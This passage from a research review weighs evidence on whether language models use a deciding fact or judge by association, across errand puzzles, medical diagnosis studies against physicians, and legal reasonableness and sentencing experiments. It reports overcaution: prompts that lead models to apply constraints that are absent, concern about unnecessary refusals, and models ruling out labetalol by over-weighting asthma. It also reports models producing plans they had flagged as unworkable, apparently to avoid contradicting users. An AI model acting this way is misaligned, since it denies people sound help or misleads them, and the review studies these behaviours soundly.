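The team also tried stating the prerequisite, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. All ten models then chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout improved from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the couch's grey cover, made almost no difference. The improvement is encouraging for a bank that writes its income rule at the top of every request. But the added clause appeared only in cases where the constraint applied, so the result doesn't show whether clearer wording would also reduce unnecessary refusals.

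### Prompts that seemed to fix the problem

Researchers soon proposed ways to help models answer the car-wash question correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. Adding details about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the share of correct answers to 30%. Without those details, an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%.

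In all 17 successes under that instruction, the model described the task as something to do with the car, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person to the car wash. So supplying the relevant fact helped less than having the model write down the goal before it answered.

The remedy worked much less well inside a longer prompt. Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, it produced the right answer in all 100 trials. Inside a working product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it succeeded in 0% of trials with one user profile and 30% with another. The longer prompt included advice such as "Lead with specifics". In one case the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk." and only afterwards correctly identified the need to bring the car.

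Jo used only the question for which driving is the right answer, so an instruction that made the model always recommend driving would have looked like a complete success.

Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on both halves of their pairs, telling the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold, or to break the goal into steps. Across four models, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.04 in selectivity for DeepSeek R1. When GPT-5.4 had to list conditions, p_A hardly changed and p_R rose by 0.05, so its selectivity fell.

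A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. Under this instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its p_A barely changed, so a one-sided test would have shown no harm.

Instructions like these encourage a model to look for obstacles, even where there are none. Three of the four models also already had a p_A above 0.9, which left little room for improvement on the one-sided measure. But these points don't explain everything. On the earlier set of 500 questions, listing conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points, with gains both where constraints applied and where they didn't. A simple shift towards caution wouldn't produce both gains. The two sets differ in format, scoring and how the team built the pairs, and Li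 and colleagues don't claim to know which difference matters.

Grading can introduce the same one-sidedness. When the team showed GPT-5.4 a description of the original version's constraint during grading, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong. It made no errors when given only the question, the right answer and the response.

### Requests that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results. It tests models on 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounds them with prices, times and distances that invite calculation. A model passed only if it identified the problem and declined to produce the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which leads CORE-100, passed 14.4%.

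Part of the gap probably comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the requests. They tried out candidates on four strong models, rewrote those that a model handled correctly, and kept ones that produced failures. They acknowledge that the resulting scores expose weaknesses but don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

A model can notice the deciding fact and still fail this test. In a third of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro pointed out the problem early and then produced the plan anyway, which counted as a failure. These failures may reflect reluctance to contradict the user more than the influence of the numbers in the request, though models did avoid the trap less often when a request contained more numbers. On CORE-100, a model never has to reject a request, because one of the two options is always right.

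Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the fact alone, without the errand. The models then gave a satisfactory answer more than 90% of the time. Because the models had already noticed the problem in these cases, the experiment doesn't show whether DeepSeek V4 Pro had the relevant knowledge for the 51.8% of requests on which it never raised an objection. Jo's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recommended walking even when it had the car's location is better evidence that models fail to use what they know.

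Short instructions to check whether a request was feasible substantially raised the pass rate for both models Wu and colleagues tested. The test set has no matching feasible requests, so the results don't show whether the instructions would also make the models object to sensible plans.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested 14 models on both kinds of case. Seven clearly tended to apply constraints that were absent, two tended to miss real ones, and five were roughly balanced. GPT-5.4 was one of the five, but it leaned heavily towards the constrained answer on CORE-100. A model's tendency therefore depends on the questions, and a bank shouldn't assume that results from questions about errands will hold for loan decisions.

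### Models released since

There is little evidence on newer models. In a later poll by Opper, which took one reply from each model, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, while GPT-5.5 recommended walking. The question is also well known by now, so a model may answer correctly because it was trained on text about the question. The gift-card version would be a better test.

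SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, shows clearer progress. Its site listed Claude Fable at 81.9%, just below the human average of 83.7%. By September 2026, Tabbit had reported 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, above the human average. That average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so we can say little more than that these models are about level with people. The benchmark also scores questions one at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model that has learned to expect tricks would also see tricks in ordinary questions that have none. None of these later models appears in CORE-100's published results.

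### What would tell the three views apart

If models judge by association, they should choose the familiar option more often as the misleading cue gets stronger. Selectivity should also be low when the two versions of a case look very similar. If training also produces general procedures, reasoning models should have a selectivity close to 1, and the strength of the cue should hardly matter. People who care only about reliability would want p_A and p_R measured on their own cases.

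The results so far fit neither prediction neatly. Stronger cues lowered accuracy in 12 of 14 models, but changing a word or two was usually enough to change the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched correctly in 88 of the 100 pairs and gave the constrained answer both times in the other 12. A model that responded only to the general look of a question couldn't switch correctly that often.

A model could still show high selectivity without reasoning. "Couch" is associated with vans and "lamp" isn't, so association alone could produce the right answer to both versions. An experimenter would have to vary the object and its weight independently to tell reasoning from association.

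| Object | Stated weight | Right choice | Choice suggested by the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 60 kg | van | van |
| Lamp | 2 kg | carry it | carry it |
| Lamp | 60 kg | van | carry it |
| Couch | 2 kg | carry it | van |

With an ordinary couch and lamp, a model that decides by the word "couch" or "lamp" has a selectivity of 1, and so does a model that decides by weight. With a heavy lamp and a light couch, the model that decides by weight still scores 1, but the one that decides by the word scores −1, because it chooses the van only for the couch, which doesn't need one. The weight should appear only as a number, since a word like "inflatable" would bring associations of its own.

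If reasoning models scored near 1 on both pairs, even as the distance shrank to a few metres, that would be strong evidence against the associative view. A high score on the ordinary pair and a much lower one on the unusual pair would support the view. A result in between would resemble the distance curves, in which the deciding fact affects the answer but can be outweighed.

Another informative experiment would change only how long a model reasons before answering. Li and colleagues used the models' default settings, so they can't say whether more reasoning makes answers more selective. If p_A rose and p_R fell with longer reasoning, that would favour the view that reasoning models apply general procedures. If both rose, the extra reasoning would only be making the model more cautious.

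## Medical decisions

In medicine, the familiar pattern and the deciding fact can conflict, as they do in the car wash example. Anxiety is often the cause of breathlessness in an anxious patient, but one detail of the history can point to a clot in the lung. Some researchers have deliberately written cases like this, and language models do badly on most of them. In other studies, which compare models with physicians on real or realistic patients, the models usually do as well or better.

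### Exam questions without the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set based on the American medical licensing exam. They replaced the right option in each question with "None of the other answers", so a model had to reject every other option to answer correctly. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions of those 68, writing out their reasoning first.

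| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

The paper's text lists three of these drops under the wrong models, but its table gives the underlying counts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 63 correct answers to 57.

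Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on each. But the edit makes the questions harder for anyone. An examinee can often pick out the best option without being sure about the rest. Once that option is removed, the examinee has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. Someone who correctly rules out each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, rules out all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Physicians would presumably lose marks too, but none took the test, so nobody knows how much of the drop is specific to language models.

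The edit also leaves the patient unchanged, so the test measures whether a model will reject a plausible wrong answer, but not whether its answer changes when a deciding fact about the patient changes. The most informative result is that the two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost between 26 and 38. This is what we would expect if reasoning training reduces the weakness without removing it.

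A larger experiment suggests that newer models have the same weakness. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 had to choose between three wrong diagnoses and "None of the Above", and it chose "None of the Above" only about half the time. When the last option was "I don't know" instead, it chose that option in 25% of cases, the rate expected from random guessing. The two wordings aren't equivalent, because "I don't know" doesn't accurately describe having ruled out all three diagnoses. Even so, a physician who relied on GPT-5.2's answers in the "I don't know" version would have received a wrong diagnosis in about three quarters of cases.

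### A brain bleed without a brain

The Einstellung effect is fixation on a familiar solution even when the case rules it out. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to produce this effect. Each question contains cues that usually go with one answer, along with something that makes that answer wrong.

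In the paper's opening example, a patient who has no brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding more likely. One of the options is a brain bleed, which medical texts often describe in patients on anticoagulants. That answer can't be right, because even if the drug multiplies the risk of a brain bleed several times over, this patient's risk is still zero.

GPT-4o gave the wrong answer to a question about a patient without a brain. Its answer cited the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as a reason that a bleed was possible. But anyone without a brain would have an abnormal EEG, so the result was no evidence of a bleed. The question also didn't include how long the patient had been lethargic. The right choice was to find out more before treating anything.

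The example is medically strange, since a living patient must have at least a brainstem, and an examinee has to take the question literally to get it right. Other questions are closer to ordinary practice. In one, a patient appears to be unconscious, and GPT-4o missed the right first step, which is to try to wake them. In another, about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 recommended a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

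Five physicians averaged 66% on the full set. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. Each model's deficit was statistically significant, but several features of the test limit what follows from it:

- The researchers wrote the questions to defeat language models, so the scores don't show how often such failures happen in practice.
- Just over half the questions (53) offer the option of seeking more information. If that option is usually right where it appears, a program that always chose it would do about as well as DeepSeek-R1 without reading a single case.
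- The questions have no matching versions in which the familiar answer is correct, so a model that had learned to distrust familiar answers would look like a good reasoner.

The physicians' errors suggest that the answer key may be wrong on some questions. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians chose an answer that the key marks as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20 and reliably wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the questions are sound, because they would expect a flawed question to produce inconsistent answers. But if the key were wrong, a model that consistently chose the better answer would count as reliably wrong. The team also inspected the eight questions that both the model and most of the physicians missed and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the questions are sound.

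None of this explains away the forehead cuff, an error a physician would be very unlikely to make. But the results are from models available around the end of 2024, and physicians led the best of them by 14 points.

### Pairs that differ in the key findings

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built the matched pairs that mARC-QA lacks. They started from DDXPlus, a large collection of synthetic patient records, and kept records in which the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than half a percentage point. A language model turned each record into a short account in the patient's words, which became the control case. For the altered case, a model replaced the findings that favoured the true diagnosis with findings typical of the rival and left everything else alone, so that the right diagnosis should switch to the rival. After checks, 5,383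 pairs remained, covering 49 diseases.

The main measure is the trap rate:

trap rate = pairs where the model gets the control right but repeats that diagnosis for the altered case / pairs where it gets the control right

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.30% of the control cases correctly, or about 543 out of 1,000 pairs. In the altered versions of those 543, it kept the old diagnosis about 282 times (a trap rate of 51.87%), switched to the right one about 158 times and named some other disease about 103 times. The last two columns below are shares of the controls that each model got right.

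| Model | Controls right | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 54% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 43% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% |

The choice of near-ties makes these results hard to interpret, although they are bad for any diagnostic tool and at first sight strongly support the associative view. If two diagnoses really are almost equally probable, even a perfect diagnostician will pick the wrong one about half the time, so GPT-5's 54% may be close to the best that medical knowledge alone allows. Chen and colleagues' own system, which adds structured checks to Qwen3-32B, reached 69%, but it had already been given cases from the same collection and may have learned some of its patterns. The paper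 also describes the controls as typical cases in which prior expectations favour the true diagnosis, but the collection's own probabilities hardly favour either disease.

Another problem is that the model-written edits may leave in findings that still point to the old disease. Three models, including GPT-5, judged whether each altered case fitted its new diagnosis, and a pair was kept only if at least two said it did. Four physicians also approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs. These are serious checks, but it is easier to agree that a named diagnosis fits than to reach it unprompted. Measuring the trap rate for physicians would show how many of the altered cases mislead people as well as models.

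The trap rate is a poor test of Chen and colleagues' further claim that stronger models are easier to trap because they have stronger expectations. An erratic model can have a low trap rate. A program that named one of the 49 diseases at random would repeat its answer only about 2% of the time, so its trap rate would be about 2%. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate of any single model in the paper, but it got both cases right in only 3% of pairs, compared with 16% for GPT-5. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B each switched correctly in about 29% of the pairs where they had got the control right. Within the Qwen3 family, the trap rate fell from 54% in the smallest of the three models to 43% in the two larger ones. The paper reports no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness.

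So the evidence doesn't support the claim about stronger models. MedEinst better supports the simpler claim that models from 2025 often overlook or underweight a changed finding. GPT-5 ignored the key symptom completely in more than 35% of its errors.

### Possible diagnoses and final diagnoses

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, revealing each case in stages. Each model first had to list every plausible diagnosis (the differential diagnosis), then received more information and answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed at the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the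 time. The paper itself reports only that failure rates for differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 80%.

Much of that figure comes from the scoring, which passed an answer only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. With ten options to accept or reject, a model that judged each one correctly 85% of the time would get the whole list right only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. On a more lenient measure, the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and their accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 8 points lower than on questions about tests and 21 points lower than on final diagnosis. Differential diagnosis is still a weakness, but a hospital that read only the press release would greatly overestimate it.

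Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. That may be true, but the failure rate can't confirm it, because a list of diagnoses fails whether it has one too many or one too few. No clinicians answered the questions. The researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off, but models marketed for reasoning still did better than the others.

A smaller study, *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026), compared three models with a chief physician who had more than 15 years' experience and an attending physician who had five to eight. All five answered 125 questions from the exam that Chinese doctors must pass before they can screen pregnancies by ultrasound.

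| Examinee | All 125 questions | 20 case descriptions | 47 questions in linked sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief physician | 89.6% | 95% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 60% | 91% |
| Grok-4 | 84.8% | 70% | 96% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 84.0% | 60% | 89% |
| Attending physician | 80.0% | 65% | 77% |

The paper emphasises the 25-point gap between the chief physician and the best model on the case descriptions, and concludes that models aren't ready to reason on their own in this field. That gap is five questions out of 20, and on the same questions the models did about as well as the attending physician, who already practises. In the linked sets, where information about a case builds up from one question to the next, all three models beat the attending physician and Grok-4 narrowly beat the chief. The paper ranks these sets as more demanding than the case descriptions, so the results don't fit its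 conclusion that models are good at recall and bad at reasoning. The results also can't show much about physicians in general, because there was only one physician at each level.

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports the most recent failures. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five emergency scenarios written by clinicians. The clinicians had listed what a good answer should contain and marked 108 items as critical. The models' answers included between 32% and 42% of these.

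In one scenario, a patient was admitted with heart failure, but a blood marker of strain on the heart had since fallen from 1,240 to 680. This fall is evidence against continuing fluid overload, but all three models failed to account for it because they kept to the admission diagnosis. In another scenario, the patient had asthma and pre-eclampsia. Labetalol, a standard drug for the high blood pressure of pre-eclampsia, can narrow the airways in asthma, so a doctor should weigh the risk against the benefit. The models ruled the drug out. Their answers took the asthma into account but gave it too much weight, much as models in the errand tests applied constraints that weren't there.

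Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%, so low scores were guaranteed. One scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical items that all three models missed. Without it, the share of critical items that all three missed falls from 51% to 31%. The team reports no scores for physicians.

### Physicians and models on realistic cases

Most of the studies that favour models compare them with physicians working on the same cases. The comparison closest to ordinary practice is in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). It used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told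 who had written them, and they could rarely tell. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by triage staff | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

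At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases and the two physicians in 42 and 38. The patients were randomly selected, so the sample should contain atypical cases at roughly the rate at which they arrive, and a choice of easy cases can't explain the result. But two physicians are a small comparison group, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. The physicians also worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment now and who can go home, which this task didn't test.

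In a separate set of 20 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the physicians' result. In high-stakes decisions, catching these diagnoses may matter more than average performance.

The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, collects other comparisons. Three of them tested versions of AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, with actors playing the patients.

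| Task | Underlying model | Physicians | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text consultations, 159 scenarios: first diagnosis right | PaLM 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Consultations with skin photographs and heart tracings: diagnosis in top three | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 80% |
| Care over several visits, 100 scenarios: plan appropriate at first visit | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72% | 95% |
| Simulated emergency department, 311 past cases: diagnosis right | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 78% | 88% |

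The first three rows probably exaggerate the AI's lead. The physicians had to consult by typing, which is unfamiliar to them but is the only way AMIE works. In the last row, another program generated the patients' side of the conversation from their discharge summaries, so these simulated patients may have been clearer about their symptoms than people in an emergency department. The same simulation did test whether the AI could gather evidence. The AI requested 54% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38% for physicians.

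In October 2026, Microsoft published results for a diagnostic system that works through a case step by step and simulates a panel of experts. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports 83% accuracy on complex cases, and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The evaluation was a controlled simulation, in which the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Generalists normally refer their most complex cases to specialists, so they are a weak comparison group here. Takita and colleagues' review also found that the result depends heavily on which physicians a model is compared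 with.

### Models in working clinics

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients. One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with it up to five days before seeing a clinician. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. The final diagnosis in the patient's record eight weeks later was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, and among the first three in 75%.

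Evaluators who didn't know which answers were AMIE's found no significant difference between its diagnoses and the clinicians', or in how safe and appropriate their treatment plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The two sets of answers weren't independent, because the clinicians had received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have improved their answers. Seeing AMIE's output may also have influenced the final diagnoses in the records, against which the study scored AMIE. However, only the clinicians could examine the patient. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so it didn't cover some of the cases where a single fact most often changes the right treatment.

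The largest test of patients' outcomes took place in 16 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health. Clinical officers typed their notes as usual while a tool called AI Consult checked the notes in the background. Michigan Public (2026) describes one officer who would have sent a sick child home if the tool hadn't prompted her to look again. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

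The researchers then ran a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better notes and recommendations but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. According to ReachMD, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

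The tool may still help, because when about 98% of patients do well anyway, a trial needs a very large number of them to detect an improvement. If the two groups were the same size and patients' outcomes were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more. The true interval is probably wider, because the trial randomised clinical officers instead of patients. The trial rules out little beyond a dramatic benefit or harm within two weeks. It also tested GPT-4o, one of the models that did badly when Bedi and colleagues removed the right answer, but in Kenya the clinical officer made every decision.

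### How both sets of results can be true

One model appears on both sides. OpenAI's o1 trailed five physicians by 18 points on mARC-QA and led two others by an average of 14 points at triage. The tasks differ, and so do the physicians, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, though, they show how a model can be better on average and worse in the cases that someone designed to mislead it. Let q be the share of a clinic's cases that resemble mARC-QA, with the rest like the Boston emergency cases. The model and the physicians make equally many errors when

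14(1 − q) = 18q

This gives a break-even share, q, of about 44%. Few clinics are likely to have so large a share of patients who fit a familiar pattern that one fact rules out, so by this measure o1 would make fewer errors in almost all of them. If an error in such a case did five times as much harm as other errors, the break-even share would fall to about 13%. A clinic would then need to know much more about its own patients before choosing.

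Rao and colleagues found models weakest early in a case, when little information is available. In Boston, o1 was also least accurate at triage, but it was still well ahead of both physicians. The two findings are consistent, because early diagnosis is hard for everyone. A study without physicians can make this general difficulty look like a defect of the model.

In most of these studies, the model received a summary written by someone who had already examined the patient and decided which findings were worth recording. A model that interprets such a summary well may still be poor at noticing what the summary leaves out. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built a test from hospital data and found a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on realistic clinical decisions. The AMIE consultations are the main evidence against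 this concern, because the system had to ask the questions itself.

Each view of language models therefore has some support in this evidence. The forehead cuff and the missed blood marker look like judgement by association. The smaller losses of reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' test suggest that training can reduce it. A patient in Boston may benefit most from knowing whether o1 or the available physician is more often right, which is the comparison central to the third view. But a better average is no reassurance to a patient with an atypical case, and none of the comparisons with physicians reports results for such cases separately.

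### Tests on newer models

Nearly all of these failures come from models that their developers have since replaced.

| Test | Newest models in the published results |
|---|---|
| mARC-QA | o1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| "None of the other answers" | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1; GPT-5.2 in the larger version |
| MedEinst | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Staged teaching cases | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Prenatal exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
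| Five difficult emergencies | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

None of these results covers a model from the last months of 2026. Only the "None of the other answers" test appears to have been repeated in any form, with partly different questions. The five emergencies show that some failures persisted into 2026, but not how common they were. Newer models may do much better on mARC-QA, but its questions have been public since 2025, so a high score could partly reflect training on them. The favourable evidence is just as old. The emergency study used o1, the Kenyan trial used GPT-4o and the Boston clinic used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may have a larger lead over physicians than these studies found.

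A better experiment would start from real emergency records and change one fact in each, such as a drug allergy or the date of an operation, so that the right decision changes. Physicians and a current model would each see only one version of any case, and specialists would settle the right answers beforehand. The researchers could then report selectivity for the physicians and the model. If the physicians changed their decisions much more reliably than the model, a hospital would have good reason to keep a physician in charge of such cases, even if the model had a higher average score. If the model changed its decisions as reliably as the physicians did, the failures on mARC-QA and MedEinst would be weak evidence of how current models treat patients.

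## Legal judgements, military decisions and autonomous agents

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, because it fixes in advance which fact decides the case. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because whoever applies it has to work out which facts matter, such as fog or a school nearby. If a model that judges by association applies a rule, it might let an irrelevant detail outweigh the deciding fact, as the job title did in the loan example. If it applies a standard, it might give the usual answer in unusual circumstances.

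### What people and models call reasonable

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models from 2024 and 2025 with 500 people. They asked 25 questions about quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. About half the people said what quantity was reasonable, and the rest said what was ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times, giving the quantity it judged reasonable as a number without any reasoning.

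Most of the models' answers fell within the range of people's answers, and the paper concludes that models track human judgements of reasonableness fairly well. On 19 of the 25 questions the models tended to answer higher or lower than people did, but the shift was extreme on only four. The researchers were concerned because the models' answers were more uniform than people's and often more favourable to governments and companies.

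| Question | Median for people | Median for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on an ex-employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The paper also states that the models' average answers were never wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 10 days and 90. A bias towards the government could explain that gap, but the models may instead have been recalling a legal figure that most of the public doesn't know, since American federal law generally allows 90 days to deport someone after a removal order. The same could be true of the landlord question, where the models almost always answered 24 hours,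 the period that several American states set by statute. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the answers to such questions are in the models' training data, but for these two questions it seems quite likely that they are.

If so, the models did associate a question with a familiar number, and whether that is a fault depends on how they are used. The figure in the statute is more useful to a tenant asking about her rights, but a court that used models as simulated jurors would want them to reflect the public's views, including its disagreements.

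Patel and colleagues say that the models treat a standard like a rule. Their questions can't quite establish this, because they don't describe any circumstances. Someone who answers "24 hours" to such a question may still accept ten minutes' notice when a pipe has burst. A model would be treating the standard as a rule only if it still required 24 hours in that case, which the questions didn't test.

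The researchers also found that the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other groups, but the differences are small. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the models averaged 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. The widest gap was between graduates (0.706) and people with less education (0.687). The differences are statistically significant, but that means little because the tests treated thousands of simulated draws from the survey as if they were separate observations.

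### Precedent and sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded in the same way, while the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

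Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the human result is uncertain. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes a larger follow-up that compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a claim by a passenger injured in a car accident. The experiment varied the place of the accident, the sympathy due to each side, and whether a rule or a standard determined which state's law applied. GPT-5 followed the law every time. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner explained that the judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes. The experiment counted every departure from the law as an error, which is fair under a rule but less so under a standard, where a judge is allowed to use discretion.

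If sympathy is legally irrelevant and precedent settles the appeal, GPT-4o's decisions were robust in this report's sense. This is evidence against the simplest form of the associative view, under which a sympathetic defendant should have made the model more lenient.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Judges constantly discuss precedent in their opinions and seldom admit to sympathy. Posner calls this the "official story" of law and points out that models are trained on it without information about what actually moved the judges. A model that had only learned how opinions usually read would also follow precedent and ignore sympathy, so this case may not have been atypical for a model trained on legal texts. A harder test would use an invented rule, such as always applying the law of the state where the car was registered. If GPT-5 followed that rule as reliably as the real ones,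 familiarity with legal writing couldn't explain it.

Strict rule-following can also show a lack of judgement. Suppose a statute lets a judge shorten a sentence for "exceptional hardship". A defendant's seriously ill child is then a deciding fact, and a model would be wrong to ignore it, although it was right to ignore sympathetic facts in the war crimes appeal. The experiments show that these models can set sympathy aside, but not that they can tell when they should. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. The comparison is apt because students know the rules but have little practice in deciding when a rule allows discretion.

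Models don't put doctrine first in every legal task. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) ran more than 10,000 simulated judgements and found that leading models reproduced ordinary people's reasoning where it departs from legal doctrine. For example, the models rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair, and were closer to consumers than to elite lawyers. So models can give the layperson's answer in one setting and the lawyer's in another. This fits the idea that they follow whichever kind of text the question most resembles, but it would fit equally well if they understood which role they had.

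### Consistent models that disagree

Using language models as judges would at least remove some of the noise in human judging. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from 123 retired judges with those from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, and found that the models' sentences varied much less. Nobody knows the right sentence, so the study used the judges' average as its benchmark. A model close to that average therefore shares whatever bias the judges have in common.

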